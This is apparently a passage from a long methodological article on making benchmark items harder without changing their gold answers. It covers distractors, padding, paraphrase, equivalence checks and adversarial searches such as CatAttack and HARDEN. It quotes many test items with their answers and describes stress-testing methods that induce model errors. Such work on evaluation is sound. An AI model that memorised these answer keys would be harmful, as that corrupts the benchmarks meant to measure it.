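# Making benchmark items harder without changing the right answer: methods, equivalence checks and their limits

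## What it means to make a test item harder and keep its answer

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of test items with recorded answers. Developers and researchers count how many items a model gets right, and use the score to compare it with other models or to judge whether it is ready for some use. Good items take a lot of work to write, and they become less useful as models improve. One way to get more use from them is to rewrite the inputs, adding noise, background or misleading detail to make the items harder or more like real work, while keeping the recorded answers. Nobody then has to solve the new items. This works only if the rewrite leaves the right answer unchanged, and a small change of wording can alter it without anyone noticing.

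### The parts of an item

An item has four parts: a context that supplies the facts, a question about them, the recorded correct answer (the gold answer, or label), and a rule for grading responses against that answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one well-known problem from the set, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three for breakfast, uses four to bake muffins for her friends, and sells the rest at the farmers' market for $2 each. The question is how much she makes at the market each day. The gold answer is 18, since 16 − 3 − 4 leaves nine eggs at $2 each. Grading depends only on the final number, so a model that reaches 18 by faulty reasoning gets full credit.

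Items in other formats have different parts. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a programming benchmark item as a problem statement, a reference program that solves it, a hidden set of tests, and the software that runs a submission against those tests. The gold answer and the grading rule are nearly the same thing here, because a response is right if it passes the tests. In every format, the parts have to agree with one another. If the question about Janet is changed to ask for cents instead of dollars, the facts in the context stay the same, but a grader that still uses 18 as the gold answer will mark 1,800 wrong.

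The original item is the seed item, and each rewritten version is a variant. A variant counts as harder when models get it right less often, however long or complicated it looks. Models can get it wrong for more than one reason, though. In *HARDEN*, a method for producing harder variants of financial, medical and legal items, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rewrite that changes the fiscal period in a question about a company's accounts. Scores may well fall, but the right figure has also changed, so the stored answer is no longer correct.

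### Why researchers rewrite old items

GSM8K was hard when it appeared. Extrapolating from their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model fine-tuned on the training problems would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test, tens of thousands of times more than their largest model had. By January 2025 leading models scored about 95%, according to *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025), and some developers had stopped reporting the score.

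The usual name for this state is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart and lie near the highest level that any model has reached. Their index of closeness is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

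The study is better evidence about which benchmarks have lost their power to separate models than about exactly how many have. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items in the error formula with its square root, which makes the noise look larger. With all 500 items in the formula, MATH-500 would have an index of about 0.14. When they used the full item counts across the sample, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so LiveBench gets 0.99 because its leaders had bunched together, even though they scored only around 79%.

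Newer and much harder tests are also running out of room for higher scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives scores of 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 96.0% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments. Humanity's Last Exam still leaves some room, since the same model scored 57.2% on it, even with tools.

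Leakage is a separate motive. Public items end up in the text on which developers train models, and a model can then repeat an answer it has seen. *Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024) imitated this by training a small Llama 2 model on test items from GSM8K and three other benchmarks. The model's scores on the original items rose, but its lead over the untouched model shrank on rewritten items, most clearly in groups of variants that posed new questions with new answers. A model that has memorised 18 for the problem about Janet's ducks may well be right on any recognisable variant whose answer is still 18, so rewriting items without changing the answer is probably a rather weak remedy for leakage. Keeping test sets private does not seem to prevent saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found private sets about as saturated as public ones, although they had only four private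 sets.

Another reason to make items harder is realism. Benchmark inputs tend to be short and tidy, with every fact relevant, while the documents a company feeds to a deployed system are often long, messy and full of irrelevant details. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a high score on clean inputs is therefore weak evidence that a system will be reliable in use. They assume this and do not test it against the record of any deployed system, but it explains why many rewrites add clutter without changing the underlying problem.

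### Keeping the meaning, keeping the answer, changing the answer

Wang and colleagues print several versions of the problem about Janet, which differ in what they hold fixed. One only rewords the problem. Her daily egg production is 16, she consumes three each morning, and she still has nine eggs to sell at the same price. The seed and the variant are semantically equivalent, meaning that they say the same thing, so they must have the same right answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) keeps strictly to semantic equivalence, using 677 pairs of GSM8K problems that differ only in the characters' names or in how a number is written, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". A model that solves the first problem in a pair but misses the second has failed because of the wording alone.

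Another version gives Janet cows that produce four litres of milk a day, and she drinks one litre at breakfast. She does the same things with the eggs as before. The milk is a distractor, meaning added material that looks relevant to the question but doesn't affect the right answer. It is a distractor only because of an added statement that Janet keeps the rest of the milk and sells only the remaining eggs.

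Suppose the rewrite had left that clause out and kept the seed's wording, in which Janet sells "the remainder" at the market. The remainder could then mean nine eggs, or nine eggs and three litres of milk. The price per egg suggests the first reading but doesn't settle it. A reader who assumes that Janet keeps the milk gets $18, but one who assumes that she sells it has to reply that the problem gives no price for milk (at $1 a litre, she would make $21), and the grader will mark that reply wrong. The gold answer has become debatable, even though the number of eggs, their price and the question are unchanged.

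With the clause in place, adding the cows is an answer-preserving edit, meaning a change to the input that leaves the gold answer correct. The edit still changes the meaning, because the original story was only about ducks and the new one also describes cows.

Jia and Liang (2017) drew this distinction early on, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They considered paraphrase unreliable because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they chose to change the meaning openly and preserve the answer. To a paragraph about John Elway, the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". When asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had correctly answered Elway switched to Dean. Across sixteen systems, additions of this kind reduced the average F1 score, which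 measures word overlap with the right answer, from 75% to 36%. For a variant to be valid, a human reader has to judge the recorded answer correct for the new text, even if the text's meaning has changed.

More recent work often blurs the two conditions. *Brittlebench* (2026) counts a change as "semantics-preserving" when it leaves the expected gold answer as it was and removes no information that the question needs. By that definition, the version with cows preserves the semantics of the version with ducks. *AgentDiff* (2026) similarly lists inserting irrelevant context among its "meaning-preserving" rewrites. These labels can mislead reviewers about what to check. A reviewer who takes "same meaning" literally will reject the version with cows, even though its answer is still correct. If reviewers check only for general similarity, they may accept the version without the clause about the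 milk, because it differs from the good one by a few words.

Some rewrites change the answer on purpose and record the new one. In another version of the problem, the ducks lay 20 eggs, Janet eats five, and the price is $2.50, so the gold answer becomes 27.50. Small edits like these can show whether a model notices a detail that matters. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) builds its test items this way and describes adversarial examples that leave the label unchanged as almost the methodological opposite. *BenchEvolver* replaces the whole problem. It changes the reference program first, then derives a new statement and new tests from it. Such methods must establish a new answer for every variant, sometimes by running a program.

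Most of what follows concerns answer-preserving edits that change the meaning of an item. These edits allow much more varied additions than paraphrase does and don't require solving each item again, but somebody or something has to confirm that the old answer is still correct. An edit can also preserve the answer without making the item harder. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, added noise had only a limited effect on scores.

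### Two ways for a check to go wrong

An equivalence check is any procedure for deciding whether the gold answer still holds for a variant. People can do this, but for thousands of variants the checker is usually an LLM judge, a language model prompted with a description of the task. Wang and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4 both to write variants and to verify them.

The check can pass a variant whose gold answer is no longer right (a false acceptance), such as the cow problem that doesn't say what happens to the milk. It can also discard a variant whose gold answer is still right (a false rejection), perhaps because only one of the two texts mentions milk.

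False acceptances put items with wrong answers into the benchmark, where correct responses to them are marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 variants have a wrong recorded answer. A model that solves every problem then scores 95%, and a model that happens to give the recorded wrong answers can score higher. When the leading models are within a point or two of each other, these errors are enough to change their ranking. They also make the rewriting look more successful than it was, because all 50 items appear difficult.

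Vendrow and colleagues document this kind of damage in benchmarks that people wrote. One item in SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, states that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags of cookies you have. The gold answer is 2, so a model that replies 14 is marked wrong. The researchers sampled fifteen older benchmarks and inspected every sampled item that at least one of several strong models had missed. In most of the fifteen, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The other failures were real, and on most of the cleaned sets every model they tested still made mistakes. The noise had made these mistakes easy to overlook because people in the field had come to blame the last few percent on bad labels.

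A rewritten benchmark inherits the errors in its seed items. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contained serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues put the share of faulty items at about 5%, and their method misses any item on which every model's answer matched an incorrect reference answer. Benchmarks written by experts also contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. If the seed's answer is wrong, a rewrite that keeps it produces another wrong item, and a check that only compares the variant with its seed cannot detect the error.

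Wrongly rejecting a variant does much less harm than wrongly accepting one. The rejected variant is never used to test a model, so it cannot distort a score, and developers can generate another from the same seed. This wastes only computing time and perhaps some of the reviewers' time. This holds as long as the rejections are more or less random. A checker that discards nearly every variant with a long or untidy context would leave a benchmark with correct answers but very little of the mess that the rewriting was supposed to add.

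## Kinds of edit and how each can change the right answer

Some edits rarely change the right answer and others often do, depending mostly on what they do to the sentences the answer follows from. Methods that search for harder variants, such as HARDEN, draw on a list of edits, and most edits in use belong to one of five families. Roughly from least to most risky, these are: typing noise and reformatting, paraphrase, neutral padding, distractors, and indirection, which moves a needed fact into a footnote or states it using a synonym. This order is a judgement, because researchers have measured how often edits change the answer on different tasks and by different standards.

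### Typing noise and reformatting

Scrambling letters can turn "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" into "Jnaet's dukcs lay 16 egsg per day" without changing the right answer, which is that she earns $18. But if the program also scrambles digits, 16 may become 61. Janet then has 54 eggs to sell and earns $108.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used noise of this kind as a baseline in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, a study of systems that use evidence to label claims true or false. They altered letters in about a tenth of the words in each claim but skipped words of one or two characters. That rule would spare Janet's 16 but not, by itself, a year such as 2009. They also swapped two words at random positions. This can do more harm than a typo, because it can turn "Brazil beat Italy" into "Italy beat Brazil", which reads normally but reverses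 the fact.

Reformatting fails in similar ways. If a rewrite turns 3 April 2026 into 03/04/2026, many American readers will read it as 4 March. If the gold answer is the letter of a multiple-choice option, shuffling the options can move the right answer to another letter. A program can prevent most of these failures by locking numbers, names and negations before it adds noise, and by updating the letter after a shuffle.

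### Paraphrase

*GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write eight variants of each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, including one paraphrase. In one original problem, Janet eats three eggs "every morning" and bakes with four "every day". In the paraphrase, she eats three for breakfast and uses four for muffins, and the reader has to infer that this happens daily. The question also changes from what she makes at the market to what she makes there by selling eggs. The answer is still 18, but both changes slightly alter the meaning. If Janet also sold milk at the market, only the original question would include the milk money.

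When a paraphrase changes the right answer, the cause is usually a change to a small word or phrase. For example, suppose a problem asks for the chance of at least 10 heads in 12 flips of a fair coin, given that the first two are heads. The answer is 7/128. If a paraphrase turns "at least 10" into "more than 10", the answer drops to 11/1024, though the two texts would score as nearly identical on similarity measures. Contracts and medical guidance contain many such words and phrases, including "may", "up to" and "unless".

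Leite and colleagues' paraphrases averaged 15.4 tokens, against 17.5 for the original claims, although the prompt asked the model to keep the length. The difference may only reflect tidier wording, but dropping a qualifier would also shorten a claim, so the missing words are worth checking.

Paraphrase also tends not to make items much harder. Li and colleagues found models relatively resilient to it and far weaker on distractors.

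### Neutral padding

Padding adds text that has nothing to do with the question. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives to the end of the coin problem above. A model that had answered 7/128 to the original problem answered 7/32 to the padded one. The remark doesn't change the probability, so the new answer is the model's error.

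An automated search called CatAttack found such remarks. GPT-4o rewrote 1,618 mathematics problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve, revising each one up to twenty times until V3 failed. V3 failed on rewrites of 574 problems, and the stronger DeepSeek R1 also failed on 114 of these. People who read the successful rewrites found that only 60% kept the original problem's meaning, and R1's answer was wrong on about 80% of those. Multiplying the two gives 48%, so roughly 55 of the 114 apparent successes were real errors on valid items. Many rewrites changed the problem's meaning even though a model had checked each revision for such changes during the search.

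Rajeev and colleagues took three endings from the survivors that can be added to any problem, and only the remark about cats is neutral. Another is advice to always save at least 20% of earnings for future investments. They added it to a problem in which Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month, and takes ten months to recover the cost. Her monthly revenue must be $4,000. With the advice added, the model answered $4,625. Kim would need that revenue if she saved a fifth of each month's profit and repaid the cost from the rest, because she would have to clear $3,125 a month to have $2,500 left. The model had treated the advice as a fact about Kim. That reading is probably not the best one, but it is coherent, and the advice is relevant to a problem about money.

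The last ending is a question suggesting that the answer might be around 175. In the printed example, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. Rajeev and colleagues report that adding this question changed the model's answer for Bob's weight from 171.43 to 160. The algebra gives 160, so in this example the supposedly misled answer is correct.

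The effects on R1 are consistent with this. The savings advice raised its error rate to 1.7 times the baseline and the leading question raised it to 2.0 times. The cat remark left it at 1.0 times, even though Rajeev and colleagues write in their abstract that the remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Truly irrelevant padding seems to leave the right answer unchanged but add little difficulty, so it may be most useful as a control for the effect of extra length. Whether padding is irrelevant also depends on the item, so a sentence about sleeping cats would need checking in a problem about a pet's day.

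### Distractors

A distractor has to look relevant, but the more relevant it looks, the closer it comes to changing the problem. In Li and colleagues' version of the duck problem, Janet feeds two eggs to her parrot, but a neighbour gives her two to replace them, so she still has nine to sell and the answer is still $18. Without the neighbour's eggs, she would have seven to sell and the answer would be $14. Li and colleagues make nearly the same edit, with two eggs going into a homemade hair mask, in a separate kind of variant that is meant to change the answer.

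Li and colleagues report that GPT-4's distractors, which were meant to leave the final answer unchanged, sometimes affected it. Their annotators revised 18.85% of all GPT-4's variants. This percentage covers all eight kinds of edit, including those for which GPT-4 had to supply a new answer, so it does not estimate how often distractors fail. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a later system that aims to rewrite GSM8K and GSM-Plus problems without fresh labelling, but the three datasets released with it still went through full human validation.

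The practice began with Jia and Liang's 2017 work on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. To write the added sentence, they replaced the names and numbers in the question with similar ones, invented an answer of the same type, combined the altered question and invented answer into a statement, and had crowdworkers correct it. Because the new sentence describes a different event, it adds a competing answer without contradicting the real one.

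Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, brought the idea to arithmetic with a dataset called GSM-IC. They chose 100 GSM8K problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets. How many more does she need? The inserted sentence comes from a template with three settings:

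- its topic, which may be close to the story (someone's daily trip to the bus station) or remote from it (someone's shoe size);
- the name of the person, which may overlap with the story ("Jeanne's neighbor") or not ("Ada");
- the size of the number, which counts as in range if it lies within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution.

Combining the settings produced 58,052 items from the 100 problems. Shi and colleagues checked by hand that the inserted sentences were acceptable English and did not change the solutions. Of the problems a prompting method could solve without an inserted sentence, it could solve at most 18% consistently across all the inserted sentences. Overlapping names affected the results, but the size of the number hardly did.

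Even these cautious insertions have odd effects. In one of the printed examples, the added sentence says that Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometres to the bus station. Jeanne needs 13 tickets and has 5, so the gold answer is also 8, and a model that copied the distractor would get full credit. In another, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question asks for Jessica's age. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. Jessica is still 24, but the father would have been 14 when Claire was born, which might make a careful reader suspect a mistake in the problem.

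Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, added distractors to Bangla versions of two sets of word problems and sorted them into three types by how they mislead. A related-entity distractor gives somebody else's quantity of the same thing, such as the 18 lollipops Jean's sister has when the problem is about Jean packing her own 30 into bags. An orthogonal attribute measures something the question doesn't ask about, such as the hours a man spends walking when the question is how many miles he covers. A null-effect event is one that is planned, cancelled or reversed, as when Lloyd's friend wants three dozen eggs but doesn't take them.

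Each type of edit can change the answer in a different way. A related-entity distractor changes it if the text doesn't make ownership clear and the reader can pool the lollipops. An orthogonal attribute is safer, as long as no part of the question can be read as asking about it. A null-effect event leaves the answer unchanged only if the wording cancels its effect. Lloyd earns $294 a week, and one model subtracted $6 for the three dozen eggs his friend did not buy. This is best counted as an error because the problem says that he sells what his hens lay, although it doesn't mention another buyer for those eggs.

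Al Nazi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check the variants, then had one Bangla speaker with mathematical training review them. They kept 3,685 of a possible 3,750. Related-entity distractors produced the highest error rates, from 46% to 94% across groups of models, compared with 24% to 81% for orthogonal attributes.

One published failure has another cause, a contradictory sentence that was already in the seed problem. In the English translation of the walking problem, Pancho walks 20 miles a day and "except for weekends, he walks 10 miles". The gold answer of 120 assumes 20 miles on weekdays and 10 at weekends, but the literal reading is the reverse, which gives 90. The model Qwen 3 8B reasoned in circles without giving an answer, and the printed part of its reasoning is almost entirely about this contradiction. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the failure instead to the problem's structure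 and the added walking times.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, take almost the opposite view of what makes a good distractor. Their rules require it to have a direct numerical relation to things already in the story and forbid hints that it is unnecessary, such as "but he doesn't buy any". Such hints make distractors easy to spot, but they also keep many of them from changing the answer. The examples that work best under these rules use a condition that is never met. In one, five friends run up a bill of $25, and the restaurant adds a $5 service fee only to bills above $26. The bill is below the threshold, so the fee doesn't apply and no hint is necessary. But it is only $1 below, so a later edit that raised one price by $2 would change the answer through both the higher price and the added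 fee.

### Indirection

Unlike padding and distractors, indirection changes a sentence that supports the answer, by moving part of its information elsewhere. For example, Janet might sell her eggs "at her usual price (see note 1)" instead of "for $2 per fresh duck egg", with note 1 giving the usual price as $2 an egg. The answer is still 18, but a reader has to look in two places to find it. If the rewriting model makes the note more lifelike by changing the price to "$2 an egg in spring and summer", the answer depends on the season, which the problem doesn't mention. For the answer to stay the same, the pointer must lead to the right note, the note must cover this case, and any new term must mean what the old one did.

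Synonyms cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Leite and colleagues asked a model to rewrite claims using persuasion techniques, one of which, obfuscation, replaces plain wording with vague wording. One of the false claims was that the ending of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* is unrelated to Thanksgiving. The model rewrote this to say that the ending has "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season". The film ends at a Thanksgiving dinner, which refutes the original claim, but whether it refutes the new version depends on whether "the holiday season" includes Thanksgiving and what "a nuanced disconnect" means.

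In another case, "the Malaysian plover" becomes "the species". A reader who is given the evidence about plovers can still tell that the claim about its eggs is false, but a reader without it can't find out which bird the claim is about. The same variant can therefore be valid when the evidence is supplied and invalid when the model has to search for it. In Leite and colleagues' retrieval tests, obfuscation removed so much identifying detail that, on one dataset, the share of the needed evidence that a keyword search placed in its top five results fell by 53 percentage points.

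Their study is unusual because they measured how often the original label stayed correct for each technique separately. They sampled 30 rewritten claims for each of 23 techniques. A trained annotator saw the rewritten claim and the evidence, but not the original claim, and judged the rewritten claim true, false or impossible to decide. These are the results for six of the techniques.

| Technique | Label kept | Label reversed | Undecidable |
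|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Obfuscation | 93% | 0% | 7% |
| Red herring (changing the subject) | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| False dilemma | 57% | 7% | 37% |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 37% | 3% | 60% |
| Appeal to fear | 7% | 0% | 93% |

With only 30 claims per technique, small differences mean little. Obfuscation's 28 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 98%. This still suggests that vague synonyms are less risky than their place at the end of this list implies, at least for one-sentence claims presented with the evidence. The gap between repetition and appeal to fear is far too wide to be chance. Given the same instruction to preserve the facts, the same model did so nearly every time for one technique and almost never for the other.

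Of the 690 claims, 185 lost their original label: 170 became undecidable, and 15 switched from true to false or the reverse. A bad rewrite therefore usually left an item with no right answer. Reviewers can easily miss this if they ask only whether the answer has changed, so it is better to ask whether a reader could still work it out.

Leite and colleagues dropped the eight techniques that kept the label 80% of the time or less. The other fifteen kept it in about 90% of the sample, so roughly a tenth of the claims behind their main results had unreliable labels. A few of the seed claims also have doubtful labels. One printed claim, that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, is labelled "false", but the evidence beside it describes the album that way.

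### When more text can overturn an answer

An edit that only adds text keeps every fact that supported the answer, but it is guaranteed to preserve the answer only if the task is monotone. A task is monotone if, whenever a text T establishes an answer A, T together with any further text S also establishes A. Deduction in ordinary logic works like this. If all ducks lay eggs and Daisy is a duck, it follows that Daisy lays eggs, whatever other premises are added. In a non-monotone task, some answers rest partly on what the text leaves out, and adding text can remove that support.

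Questions of the kind in SQuAD are close to monotone, meaning that adding a sentence to the passage usually leaves the right answer unchanged. Jia and Liang's added sentence about Jeff Dean, for example, didn't change John Elway's age. The main requirement is that the new sentence doesn't contradict the old ones. In classical logic, the original answer would still follow from contradictory sentences, because everything does. But a reader has to decide which sentence to believe, and the gold answer then depends on that choice.

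Adding text to an item can change the right label in ContractNLI, a dataset of non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs an agreement with a statement, and the label records whether the agreement supports the statement, contradicts it, or does not mention the matter. If the statement is that the receiving party may share confidential information with its employees, and the agreement is silent on this, the right label is "not mentioned". A rewrite that adds realistic boilerplate, including a definition of "Representatives" that covers employees and a clause allowing disclosure to them, changes the label to "support", even though all the original sentences remain and mean the same thing. Added text can change the other two labels too, because contracts are full of exceptions, and a new clause that begins "notwithstanding the above" can cancel an earlier permission.

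PubMedQA is a set of questions about biomedical abstracts, answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". One question asks whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards, and the gold answer is "yes". If an edit adds that the effect disappeared in patients over 75, "maybe" becomes at least as good an answer. An added result can also change a "maybe" to "yes" or "no", because "maybe" often means that the evidence is thin or mixed. The model writing the variant may add such a result as if it were harmless clinical background.

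Arithmetic problems differ from deduction because their answers depend on unstated assumptions. In the duck problem, the answer of 18 depends on the reader assuming that the story lists everything that happens to the eggs. The text doesn't state that the eggs Janet eats and bakes with are the only ones she doesn't sell, so adding another event, such as two eggs breaking, changes the answer without contradicting the text. Li and colleagues also create variants by removing a needed number, such as how many eggs the ducks lay. The right response is then to point out that the number is missing, and any later edit that supplies it makes that response wrong.

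How much a reviewer must read depends on this difference. For a near-monotone item, the reviewer usually only needs to check that the inserted text doesn't conflict with the passage holding the answer, but for a non-monotone item they have to work out the answer again from the whole text. A generator could also block substantive clauses from being added to items labelled "not mentioned" while allowing them elsewhere.

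### Readers expect every fact to matter

An addition can also mislead without adding a premise for the answer. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that people expect each other to be relevant in conversation and to say no more than the purpose requires. When a remark seems irrelevant, the listener looks for an interpretation that makes it relevant. Adding a sentence to a benchmark item therefore suggests to the reader that the sentence matters.

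School problems strengthen this expectation. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children worked out a number, such as 36. The French educationist Guy Brousseau used the term "didactic contract" for the unspoken rules that pupils learn to follow in class. In arithmetic, these commonly include the rule that every problem has an answer and every number in it should be used. The captain problem has no answer, unlike a valid item with a distractor, but a distractor relies on the same habit of using every number. Models also learn from many problems that follow this rule. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, less accurate.

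When an edit adds an irrelevant number, a wrong answer that uses it is hard to interpret. The solver may have failed to understand the problem, or may have assumed that the author included the number because it was needed. Whether the recorded answer is fair depends on how strongly the wording encourages that assumption.

### The dispute over GSM-NoOp

The best-known argument about this concerns GSM-NoOp, a set of items by researchers at Apple. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates that they could fill with new names and numbers. They then made GSM-NoOp by adding a statement to each problem that seems relevant but doesn't affect the solution. (In programming, a "no-op" is an instruction that does nothing.) GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the templated problems and 63.1% with the extra statements. OpenAI's o1-preview, then one of the strongest reasoning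 models, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. The researchers concluded that the models match patterns and do not truly understand the mathematics.

In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The gold answer for the total is 190 (44 + 58 + 88), but two models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

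Critics objected that the clause makes the question ambiguous. *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), a blog post that appeared within days, makes this argument in Grice's terms. If a friend asked this question in a pub, the listener would assume the size of the five kiwis mattered, perhaps because small ones don't count. The word "but" adds to that impression. The blogger then gave ChatGPT the same problem with a warning that test questions may contain irrelevant information meant to mislead, and it answered 190. The blogger tried one problem once and did not run the same model without the warning, so the result shows little about GSM-NoOp as a whole. But it fits an earlier and much larger result from Shi and colleagues, who found that an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information consistently improved scores on GSM-IC.

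Mirzadeh and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the statements are irrelevant. One is the wording of the questions. In another item, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. They point out that the word "now" means this year's prices apply, and they are right, because last year's prices don't affect what Liam pays today.

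The other evidence comes from an experiment in which Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight worked examples before each item. In one version, the examples were the same problem with different numbers and without the extra statement, so that the model could see the required steps. In another, they were different GSM-NoOp problems whose solutions ignored the extra statement. If the models had merely misjudged the kind of question, the examples should have corrected them. Llama 3 8B did no better with either set, and a Phi-3 model gained nothing from the first and did slightly worse with the second. For these models, a mistaken assumption that the author meant the extra statement to be used is a poor explanation. But both models were small even for 2024, and some other weak models improved a great deal when they saw the same problem solved eight times. The results are also weak evidence about GPT-4o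 or o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues later added an appendix replying to critics, but it covers their statistics, not the wording of the items.

The remaining example is harder to defend. A customer buys ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each. How much more do the loaves cost than the muffins, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins? The gold answer is $60, because giving food away doesn't change what it cost. Both o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated food and answered $39. But the question makes the donation a condition, so a reader may assume it matters and compare only the food the customer keeps. $60 is still the better answer, but not so clearly that answering $39 proves a failure to reason.

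*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested the objection on a larger scale. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new statements for 1,000 of the templated problems, using the three published examples as a guide. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 (12.4%) of the 945 usable statements to be truly irrelevant. The unfiltered set lowered scores about as much as Apple's items had. On the 117, the three models tested lost between zero and two points, none of these losses distinguishable from zero. One of the three was the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so better models cannot fully explain the small losses.

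The filter has weaknesses. Opus 4.6 also audited the statements and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Agreement between the two was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement). GPT-5.5 was right to reject some statements, such as one saying that officials later reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers, which changes his total. But it also rejected a statement that the goods had been on sale for €12 each a month earlier, which doesn't affect today's bill, just as last year's prices didn't affect Liam's. Some of the statements that passed are easy to ignore, such as a discount that applies only to larger orders and a remark that some of the boys in a group have sisters in it. GPT-5.5 probably discarded valid but difficult distractors along with the invalid ones, which would by itself shrink the drop. However,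 the drop was also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus kept.

On balance, the evidence favors the objection for strong models. Many model-written distractors in this style can be read in more than one way, and these seem to cause a large part of the lost accuracy. How far this applies to Apple's own items will stay uncertain until outsiders can read them. The results for the small models hold whether or not Apple's items are ambiguous.

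The simplest remedy when writing new variants is to state in the item that some of the information may be unnecessary. A wrong answer can then no longer be excused on the grounds that a cooperative reader would have used every number, though the statement also warns the model to look for distractors. The warning is less necessary in longer documents, because readers don't expect every clause of a forty-page contract to bear on one question. A sentence that would make a four-line word problem ambiguous may therefore be fair in a contract, as long as it doesn't supply a fact that the answer assumed was missing.

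## Searching for variants that models fail

A single edit of the kinds described above often doesn't change a strong model's score. HARDEN finds harder variants by trial and error. For each seed item, it generates dozens of variants, discards those that fail its checks, gives the rest to the model under test, and keeps the ones the model gets wrong most often. Other methods search in similar ways but use different rules for which variant to keep.

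### Difficulty as a constrained search

Let x be the input of the seed item, y its gold answer and x′ a variant. The task model, which is the model under test, answers x′ T times, and the variant's score is the average grade:

s(x′) = (1/T) · Σₜ Grade(ŷₜ, y)

Here ŷₜ is the t-th response. Each response earns 1 or 0, so the score is the share of responses that match the gold answer. Kumaran and colleagues look for the variant with the lowest score that meets four conditions:

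- correctness: the text still contains the evidence needed to reach y;
- realism: the text could plausibly turn up in the field it comes from;
- validity: the benchmark's own software can still run the item;
- a score above zero: at least one of the T responses is right.

Without the correctness condition, the search could succeed by deleting a number that the question needs. The condition on the score is meant to remove variants that no longer work as a task, but with ten responses per variant it is a rough filter. PubMedQA and ContractNLI have three possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in ten tries 98% of the time. The condition also discards some sound variants, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a variant will miss all ten times in about 35% of cases.

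### One item through four generations

Kumaran and colleagues sampled 200 items each from PubMedQA, ContractNLI and FinQA. FinQA questions are about companies' financial reports and require a short calculation from a table and the text around it. The task models were the 35, 122 and 397 billion parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a family of models with downloadable weights. The mutation model, which writes the variants, was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

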